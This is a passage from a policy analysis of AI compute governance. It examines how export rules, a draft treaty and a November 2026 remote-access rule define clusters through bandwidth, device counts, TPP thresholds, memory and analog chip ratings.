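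A regulator could instead regulate the rack, with one licence and one set of limits for everything inside. But a rack's contents can change. Cerebras's new CS-4 rack holds three wafers, each in a removable module. Cerebras's *The Fastest AI Just Got Faster* (2026) advises customers to install the racks first and slide in the processors later, so a rack could arrive with one wafer and gain two more after inspection. A single unit can also span several racks, as Huawei's already fills 16 and NVIDIA plans to join eight.

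A better rule would define the unit as all the accelerators that can exchange data above some speed. Inspectors would still have to trace the connections carefully. Cerebras (2026) introduced direct links between wafers, within and across racks, that need no switch. Xie, Shan and Chu (2026), in *Cerebras's Next Generation CS-4*, infer that the wafers' network cards can also pass data along from one wafer to the next. A long chain of wafers could then work as one unit without a central switch for an inspector to find.

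The last remedy is to cap only the traffic that leaves the unit. The wafer looks well suited to this because all its external traffic passes through two modules, one at each end. Each module contains a reprogrammable chip that translates Cerebras's own signals into Ethernet, and a regulator could in principle require that the chip be programmed to count or slow the data. But customers can replace the modules on site, so an inspector would have to seal them.

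A strict bandwidth cap around a single wafer would stop most inference on large models, because the model has to be spread over many wafers. Xie and colleagues estimate that DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, needs about 20 wafers to handle very long texts, and about 40 to serve 256 requests at once. Every token's activations must pass from wafer to wafer. For a model as wide as Llama 3.1 405B, these activations total 33 KB per token at each crossing, so the 125 KB/s cap that Scher and Thiergart proposed for a pod would allow fewer than four tokens per second. The cap would have to go around the whole group of 20 to 40 wafers.

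Cerebras is also designing its systems to share inference with other companies' chips, which read the prompt and send the cached results to the wafers. A strict bandwidth cap around the group would block most of that traffic too.

If a regulator exempted links to the external memory servers that store the parameters, as the 2022 rule did for links to volatile memory, wafers could exchange gradients through those servers. If the cap covered those links, it would restrict training even on one wafer. A WSE-3 Turbo that processed 131,072 tokens at a time, as each copy of Llama did, would need to receive parameters at about 48 GB/s and send gradients at 24 GB/s. A regulator should therefore count the memory links, or put the memory servers inside the boundary and check that no other wafers use them.

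A cap of 600 GB/s, or 300 GB/s each way, would be much too generous for a whole NVIDIA rack. If a developer exchanged 4-bit updates every 100 steps, a rack of 72 Rubins would need only about 3 GB/s each way, a hundredth of what the cap allows. The cap would slow training if the developer kept using ordinary data parallelism, which would need about 1.1 TB/s each way with Llama's batch settings.

### How much one unit could train in a year

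A cap on external links doesn't affect training inside one unit, so the smallest training run the cap can stop depends on how many operations the unit can perform in the time available and how large a model its memory can hold.

For NVIDIA's rack, assume that the GPUs run at 35% of their rated speed for 8-bit training, which is 17.5 × 10¹⁵ operations per second each. A year has about 31.6 million seconds, so the total is

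72 × 17.5 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 31.6 million ≈ 1.4 × 10²⁵ operations.

That is about two thirds of the estimate for GPT-4. At 20 tokens per parameter, the best use of a year's computing would be to train a model of roughly 340 billion parameters. The rack's 20.7 TB of memory could hold a model of about 1.7 trillion parameters during training, so memory would not be the main constraint.

One rack could repeat DeepSeek-V3's main training run in just over three months at 35% of its rated speed, or in about six months at the roughly 20% that DeepSeek achieved on its H800s. Even if a government isolated every rack from the others, each one could therefore still produce a model comparable to some of the best of 2024.

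The result depends on the number format. At 16 bits, the rack would perform 3.2 × 10²⁴ operations in a year. NVIDIA also rates it for 4-bit training at twice the 8-bit speed, which would give 2.8 × 10²⁵ operations, more than GPT-4's training used. However, a developer might not reach the same quality or the same share of rated speed with 4-bit numbers.

For the wafer, the best available evidence is a claim in Cerebras's 2024 announcement that 2,048 WSE-3 systems could train Llama 70B in a day. Llama 2 was the current version at the time, and Meta trained it on 2 trillion tokens, so training it would take about 8.4 × 10²³ operations. Each wafer would have to average 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per second, or 30% of its estimated speed on ordinary data, which is plausible. A WSE-3 Turbo running at twice that rate would perform about 3 × 10²³ operations in a year.

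| Unit | Assumed speed | Operations in a year | Relative to GPT-4 | Memory inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rubin GPU | 35% of 8-bit rating | 1.9 × 10²³ | 1/110 | 0.29 TB |
| WSE-3 Turbo | Twice Cerebras's 2024 claim | 3 × 10²³ | 1/70 | 0.04 TB |
| CloudMatrix 384 | 35% of 16-bit rating | 3.3 × 10²⁴ | 1/6 | 49 TB |
| NVIDIA rack | 35% of 8-bit rating | 1.4 × 10²⁵ | 2/3 | 20.7 TB |
| Atlas 950 (as announced) | 35% of 8-bit rating | 9 × 10²⁵ | 4 | 1,180 TB |

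Memory would limit a wafer with no outside links long before computing power did. In a year, the wafer could train a model of under 4 billion parameters on more than 13 trillion tokens, which might produce a good small model but nothing near the frontier. With its own memory servers, it could train a model of about 50 billion parameters on a trillion tokens.

Xie and colleagues consider a group of 40 wafers practical for serving a large model. That group could perform about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, almost as many as NVIDIA's rack, but its built-in memory would limit it to training models of about 150 billion parameters. The similar totals are partly a coincidence, but they suggest that the difficulty of allowing inference while preventing training isn't specific to GPUs.

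A system-on-wafer of the kind TSMC plans might not even be limited by memory. If one wafer had the computing power and memory of 40 Rubins, it could perform about 8 × 10²⁴ operations in a year, over a third of the number used to train GPT-4, and an inspector could not access any of its internal links. The January 2026 definition exempts links within a package, so these links would not count as interconnect bandwidth.

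The smallest run that a cap can stop also grows with each generation of hardware. StorageReview's *NVIDIA Launches Vera Rubin Architecture at CES 2026* (2026) lists 4-bit training speeds of 10 petaflops for each Blackwell Ultra GPU and 35 for each Rubin, so a rack with the same 72 GPUs can train 3.5 times as fast as its predecessor. If a regulator accepted an Atlas 950 as one unit because Huawei sells it as one, the cap would have no effect on runs below about 10²⁶ operations.

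## Should a cluster limit count devices or total computing throughput?

A rule may treat a rack, a wafer or several buildings as one cluster, but it has to state how large a cluster may be and how to tell which machines belong to it. It can measure size by counting devices, which an inspector can do by eye, or by adding up their computing speed, which is closer to what matters for training. Governments and researchers have written several definitions since 2022, and the clusters they define range from 16 H100s to about 50,000.

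### How earlier definitions decide what belongs together

The 2022 rule on Chinese supercomputers covers a system only if it reaches the speed threshold within 41,600 cubic feet, the volume of 400 racks of the size given as an example in the definition's notes (4 by 4 by 6.5 feet). Volume is a rough substitute for measuring links, because machines packed into one room can usually communicate quickly. But fibre works just as well across a larger room. A developer with H100s could stay outside the definition by installing one eight-GPU server for every two or three rack-sized spaces, which would waste floor area but hardly slow the network.

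The result also depends on which arithmetic speed counts. The earlier figure of about 3,000 H100s assumes ordinary 32-bit arithmetic, at 67 trillion operations per second per chip, and a threshold of 200 petaflops. The H100's matrix units are just as fast at 64 bits, where the threshold is 100 petaflops, so 1,500 chips are enough. NVIDIA's TF32 format stores numbers in 32 bits but multiplies them less precisely, at about 495 trillion operations per second. If officials accepted TF32 as 32-bit arithmetic, about 400 H100s would count as a supercomputer. DeepSeek's 2,048 H800s, which the Institute for Progress thought had breached the rule, come to 137 petaflops at the ordinary 32-bit speed and about 1,000 with TF32. A chip built only for 8-bit numbers would add nothing toward either threshold.

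The Bureau of Industry and Security (2022) expected five extra licence applications a year under the section containing this rule, compared with 1,600 for the new chip controls.

Adjusted peak performance, an older measure in the same regulations, groups processors that share memory. The Bureau of Industry and Security defines processors as sharing memory when any of them can reach any memory location through hardware, "without the involvement of any software mechanism". GPUs connected by NVLink would probably count as one machine under this test, while servers connected by Ethernet would not. The test therefore describes a pod better than a volume in cubic feet does. But adjusted peak performance covers only arithmetic at 64 bits or more, so it is a poor guide to AI performance.

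Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in October 2023, required owners to report any cluster with a theoretical capacity of 10²⁰ operations per second for AI training, if its machines were in one data centre and "transitively connected" by networking of over 100 Gb/s. "Transitively" means that if A connects to B and B to C, all three count together. In September 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a permanent reporting rule that kept the capacity threshold, raised the network threshold to over 300 Gb/s and dropped the single-data-centre condition. The proposal did not count the extra speed that chips gain by skipping zeros towards capacity. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, and the proposal never took effect.

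Neither text specified the bit length of an operation. Reaching 10²⁰ operations per second takes about 50,000 H100s at 8 bits or 100,000 at 16 bits. With Rubins, it takes about 5,700 at 8 bits or 2,900 at 4 bits.

The network condition was also easy to misapply. Each GPU in OpenAI's clusters gets 800 Gb/s from eight links, so an official who measured single links might find only 100 Gb/s on each, which exceeds neither threshold. An owner could also have avoided the order by using a slower network, because the order covered only clusters that met both conditions. If each eight-GPU server had one 100 Gb/s link, the 16 servers that held a copy of Llama 3.1 405B could together send 200 GB/s. That exceeds the low estimate of 131 GB/s for exchanging gradients but is only half the higher estimate.

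The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), known as the AI Diffusion Rule, set quotas for countries and companies, so it did not need to define a cluster. Most countries outside a small group of allies could each import up to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. An exception for smaller buyers allowed each buyer up to 26.9 million TPP per year, or about 1,700 H100s, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). Shipments of 3.2 million TPP or more under this exception required advance notice, according to JD Supra.

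In an example of these quotas from the Bureau of Industry and Security, chips that a company imported under an ordinary licence counted against the host country's quota. If the company later gained national approval as a data-centre operator, it received its own allocation, separate from the country's. A quota of this kind is fairly easy to audit. It doesn't depend on how the chips are connected, so it can't distinguish one cluster of 50,000 GPUs from 500 clusters of 100.

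The lowest threshold comes from a draft treaty that Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit, published in 2025. The treaty applies to groups of more than 16 "H100-equivalents", or about 253,000 TPP, which two Rubins exceed. Chips count as one group if they are in the same place, have more than 25 Gb/s of total bandwidth between their servers, or are networked to work on the same tasks.

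| Definition | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Which machines count together | Approximate size in H100s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US supercomputer rule, 2022 | In force | 100 petaflops (64-bit) or 200 (32-bit) | Those within 41,600 cubic feet | 1,500 |
| US executive order, 2023 | Revoked | 10²⁰ operations per second | Those in one data centre on links of over 100 Gb/s | 50,000 (8-bit) |
| US reporting proposal, 2024 | Never adopted | 10²⁰ operations per second | Those on links of over 300 Gb/s | 50,000 (8-bit) |
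| AI Diffusion Rule, 2025 | Rescinded | 790 million TPP | All those under a country's quota | 50,000 |
| Draft treaty, 2025 | Proposal | 16 H100-equivalents | Those in one place, on links totalling over 25 Gb/s, or working together | 16 |
| US remote-access rule, November 2026 | In force | 12 million TPP | Those in one data centre or in linked ones | 760 |

### The November 2026 rule

Until November 2026, a Chinese company could legally rent chips abroad that it could not buy. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, traces this to a 2009 official opinion, reaffirmed in 2014, that cloud computing was not subject to the export regulations. The Bureau of Industry and Security's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), describes the new rule as a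 way to stop customers from avoiding shipment restrictions by using data centres in other countries.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer advanced AI chips if the seller knows that they are for a data centre that will provide a "significant volume" of computing power to restricted customers. A company is restricted if it or its parent company has its headquarters in Macau or in any country under a US arms embargo, such as China. Officials decide each application case by case. The rule also applies if a data centre starts to serve such customers after receiving the chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions".

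According to Morrison Foerster, a significant volume is more than 12 million TPP at a single data centre or across "linked data centers". This threshold applies to the computing power a customer can access, not to the size of the site, so a data centre with 100,000 GPUs could rent about 760 H100s to a Chinese company without a licence. In Wiley's alert, the threshold applies to an entity, while Morrison Foerster refer to companies in the plural. If each customer has a separate allowance, one site could supply ten Chinese companies with almost 12 million TPP each.

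In Morrison Foerster's paraphrase, data centres are linked if they are networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. The rule therefore partly governs networks. Suppose two data centres each provide 500 H100s, or about 8 million TPP, to the same Chinese company. Neither needs a licence if the sites are separate, but if they are linked, the total is 16 million TPP and the licence requirement applies. Morrison Foerster advise companies with several sites to consider separating the computing power they offer to these customers from the rest. An operator might therefore disconnect two sites, or never connect them, to stay below the threshold.

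*WhiteFibre launches cross-data-centre AI supercluster* (Lagonsin, 2026) describes a commercial service that joins two data centres 83 kilometres apart over 12 strands of optical fibre and presents them to customers as one cluster. These sites would almost certainly count as linked, but they would not have met the 2023 executive order's condition that all machines be in one data centre.

Ordinary cloud services are harder to classify. Many providers copy data between regions and shift work from busy sites to idle ones, mainly for reliability. Morrison Foerster's paraphrase includes no minimum bandwidth, so a provider's whole network might count as linked even if a training run could not use it efficiently. The firm expects the threshold and the method of adding up sites to be key issues in the public comment period, which runs until 19 January 2027.

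Setting no minimum bandwidth, however, has the advantage of covering sites that train together over slow links. Suppose ten data centres, each providing just under 12 million TPP, trained one model together at 35% of their rated 8-bit speed, with Llama's total batch of 16.8 million tokens. Ordinary data parallelism would need about 830 Gb/s each way at every site, but DiLoCo with 100 inner steps and 4-bit updates would need only about 2 Gb/s. A definition based on links of 100 or 300 Gb/s would not cover the DiLoCo traffic. Neither would the 25 Gb/s test in the draft treaty, although the treaty's separate test for machines that work together would. In a year, the ten sites could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁶ operations, a third of the estimate for Grok 4, though some of those operations would be needed to make up for DiLoCo's lower efficiency.

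It may still be hard to show that such sites are linked. If ten unrelated companies owned them, the customer could connect them over the internet with its own software, and each operator would know only of one tenant below the threshold. The rule requires data centres to investigate who owns and controls their customers, but someone would have to compare all ten operators' customer records to find a training run like this.

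Counting TPP also doesn't show what the customer does with the chips. The bureau aims to restrict both training and running advanced models, so it doesn't have to allow inference while preventing training. But it exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. An operator that relied on this exemption would need evidence about its workload, which an inventory of chips can't provide.

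### Converting throughput into devices

The November threshold of 12 million TPP allows the following numbers of each processor. The last column shows how much throughput a limit of 760 devices of any type would allow instead. The WSE-3 Turbo's rating is based on its estimated speed on ordinary data, and the last processor is hypothetical.

| Processor | TPP each | Devices within 12 million TPP | Total TPP of 760 devices |
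|---|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA H20 | 2,368 | 5,067 | 1.8 million |
| NVIDIA A100 | 4,992 | 2,403 | 3.8 million |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,800 | About 760 | 12 million |
| NVIDIA Rubin | 140,000 | 85 | 106 million |
| Cerebras WSE-3 Turbo | About 500,000 | About 24 | 380 million |
| Core 100 times as fast as an H100 | 1.58 million | 7 | 1.2 billion |

One rack of 72 Rubins has a TPP of about 10 million, which is below the threshold, while two racks are well above it. A core 100 times as fast as a Rubin would have a TPP of 14 million, so even one would need a licence.

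A fixed limit on the number of devices becomes weaker as chips improve. At 35% of their rated 8-bit speed, 760 H100s could perform about 1.7 × 10²⁵ operations in a year, or one thirtieth of Grok 4's estimated training compute. The same number of Rubins could perform almost nine times as many. With the hypothetical cores, the total would be more than three times Grok 4's, if their links and memory could supply data fast enough.

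A fixed throughput has the opposite effect, since it allows fewer devices each time chips improve. The Diffusion Rule's country quota, for example, covered about 50,000 H100s when the rule came out but would have covered only 5,600 Rubins by its final year. This is useful if the aim is to keep the largest possible training run constant, but it may leave a group of devices with too little memory to run large models. If each of the hypothetical cores had as much memory as a Rubin, seven of them would hold only 2 TB, which is not enough for the 6-trillion-parameter model that Lucid Computing used in its design.

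Even a fixed limit on throughput allows more capable models as training methods improve. DeepSeek-V3 performed comparably to GPT-4o but used about a seventh of the computing estimated for the original GPT-4. DeepSeek's cluster had a total throughput of 32 million TPP, but 760 of the same chips at the same efficiency could have finished the main training run in under five months. The November threshold therefore allows training a model that was among the best in 2024. A government that wanted to prevent this would have to lower the threshold over time.

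TPP also measures a rate rather than a total. A customer using 1,500 H100s for twelve hours a day would exceed the threshold, while one using 750 around the clock would not, although both would get the same amount of computing. This matters a great deal for a cloud company whose customers rent by the hour, but hardly at all for a treaty inspector who counts installed machines.

A treaty that sets its limit in H100-equivalents is in effect limiting throughput, and it needs a rate for converting other chips to H100s. A Rubin is worth about nine H100s by TPP, but it has only 3.6 times the memory and three to four times the NVLink bandwidth of one H100. In training, a Rubin might be worth 15 of the H100s Meta used for Llama, because Meta trained at 16 bits and a Rubin could train at 8. If the treaty doesn't specify how to calculate the rate, each side will prefer the one that favours its own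 chips.

### Rating analog and photonic processors

The 2023 export rule defines TPP precisely for digital chips:

TPP = 2 × trillions of multiply-and-add steps per second × bit length.

The formula for total processing performance (TPP) includes a factor of 2 because each multiply-accumulate step counts as two operations. The bit length is that of the longer input to the multiplication. If a chip supports several formats, the highest TPP counts, excluding any speedup from skipping zeros. A Rubin performs 17,500 trillion operations per second at 8 bits, so its TPP is 17,500 × 8 = 140,000. At 4 bits it is twice as fast, but its TPP is the same because the bit length is halved. This improves on the executive order, which would have treated the Rubin as twice as powerful at 4 bits.

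Analog processors have no natural bit length. A beam's brightness or a cell's conductance can take any value in a range, and noise limits how finely the receiver can tell values apart. The converters at the edges of the chip do have bit lengths, but these may overstate the precision of the result. An exact sum of 128 products of 8-bit numbers needs 23 bits. A digital chip can keep all 23, while an analog chip usually keeps only as many as its output converter can distinguish from noise.

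Precision also depends on speed. Suppose an analog chip performs 100 trillion operations per second with 6 bits of precision, which gives a score of 600. If the operator averages four readings of each result, as Meyer and colleagues did with their photonic processor, random noise falls by half and precision rises by one bit, but speed falls to 25 trillion operations per second and the score drops to 175. If the operator instead takes each reading four times as fast, noise doubles and precision falls to 5 bits, but the score rises to 2,000.

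In general, taking readings s times as fast multiplies the speed by s and removes ½ log₂ s bits of precision. With b bits at the original speed, the score is proportional to

s × (b − ½ log₂ s).

An analog chip's score keeps rising as its precision falls, until only about 0.7 bits are left, which is useless for most purposes. This calculation assumes that the noise is random and that the converters can keep up. A rule that took the highest score in any mode would therefore rate the chip by a mode nobody would use. A regulator would have to set a minimum precision and measure the chip's speed at that precision.

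The 2022 version of entry 3A090 avoided this problem by counting every analog operation as 8-bit. It also added the scores of digital and analog units on the same chip. The 8-bit rule is crude, since Envise's score would double if officials counted its operations as 16-bit, the format it uses for numbers. But manufacturers and officials would have calculated the same figure.

The 2023 rule dropped this convention. The Bureau of Industry and Security said it changed the entry partly to simplify the calculations, in response to complaints about complexity, so dropping the analog provision may have been incidental. Purely analog chips seem to fall outside the new thresholds, which require at least one digital processing unit, as Export Compliance Daily reported. The treatment of hybrid chips is less clear. The definition of TPP adds up all the processing units on a chip, so a single digital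 unit might bring the analog ones into the total, but the rule no longer gives a bit length for them.

Analog machines still come under the weaker entry 3A991.p, which hardly affects exports to China. ArentFox Schiff's *Summary of ECCN Changes* (2022) lists the entry's speed threshold without a bit length, and Envise is about eight times as fast as that threshold. Under a note in the 2023 rule, the matching entry for computers includes analog ones.

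The November 2026 rule has the same gap because it applies to chips covered by 3A090 and related entries. If a company filled a foreign data centre with photonic processors that had no digital units, their speed would probably not count towards the 12 million TPP. No such data centre exists, so the bureau has time to restore the old convention or write a better one.

A training test would be fairer than any rating based on bits. MLPerf, an industry benchmark, already measures how long a system takes to train a standard model to a set quality. An analog processor that was fast but too noisy to train the model would fail, and one that needed many extra passes would get no credit for them. Current photonic processors can't train such models, so they would score zero, which fairly reflects the threat they pose today.

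Companies normally try to do well on benchmarks, but a company facing a limit would want a low score, so it could submit poorly tuned software and improve it after the test. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) requires laboratory tests for the H200 and similar chips, but these are only a partial precedent, because confirming technical specifications is much easier than finding the best software for an unfamiliar processor. Inspectors would probably have to write their own software or use the processor's theoretical speed at an agreed precision as an upper limit.

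### Combining throughput, memory and bandwidth

Throughput alone can be a badly misleading measure of unusual hardware. Under the 2022 convention, the future optical computer that Kalinin and colleagues proposed would have a TPP of 3.2 million, so four machines would exceed the November threshold. Together they would hold only 400 million parameters, about a thousandth as many as Llama 3.1 405B has. Ordinary chips also differ in how much memory they have for the same throughput. At the November threshold, a group of H100s with 80 GB each has 61 TB, a group of Rubins has 24 TB and a group of WSE-3 Turbos has about 1 TB.

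A regulator could also set a memory threshold and exempt any group below it. But an owner can add memory later, as Cerebras does with its external servers, so the rule would have to count all the memory that the processors can reach quickly. A cap on memory could not replace the limit on throughput, because enough memory to run a very large model is also enough to train a smaller but still powerful one. Running a model of 6 trillion parameters takes about 6 TB at 8 bits per parameter. The same memory is enough to train a model of 500 billion parameters at 12 bytes per parameter. Training that model on 20 tokens per parameter would take about 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than GPT-4's training used.

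A rule's effect also depends on how it combines its measures. The 2022 chip rule restricted only chips that exceeded both its thresholds, so NVIDIA could comply by reducing whichever measure was easier to give up. Multiplying throughput by bandwidth to get a single score would have the same flaw, because a very powerful machine with almost no external links would score close to zero. Restricting anything that exceeds even one threshold would close this loophole, but it would also cover harmless equipment such as a large memory server or a fast network switch.

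Throughput and bandwidth seem more useful in separate roles, with throughput limiting the size of a group and the links between machines determining which ones belong to it. The November rule already has roughly this structure, but it lacks a clear test for ordinary cloud networks. A bandwidth figure could help there by creating a presumption. Sites whose total metered traffic stayed below a low threshold would count as separate unless evidence showed they were training a model together. Sites above it would count as linked unless the operator could explain the traffic.

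The level would have to be very low to catch the most efficient methods. In the ten-data-centre example, compression like Covenant-72B's would reduce each site's traffic to about 0.4 Gb/s, which is less than many offices use. A presumption set below that rate would heavily burden ordinary cloud companies, while a higher one would miss the most efficient methods unless other evidence revealed them.

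Counting devices would still be useful for inspection, because an inspector can't see throughput but can check each processor's model and serial number and look up its agreed rating. The adjustable cap described earlier, in which chips check one another's identities, could also use these ratings. If each chip's certificate included its rating, the regulator could issue keys up to a total TPP instead of a number of chips. A new kind of processor would need a rating before it could join a group, and until a reliable test existed, the regulator could assign it a deliberately high one.
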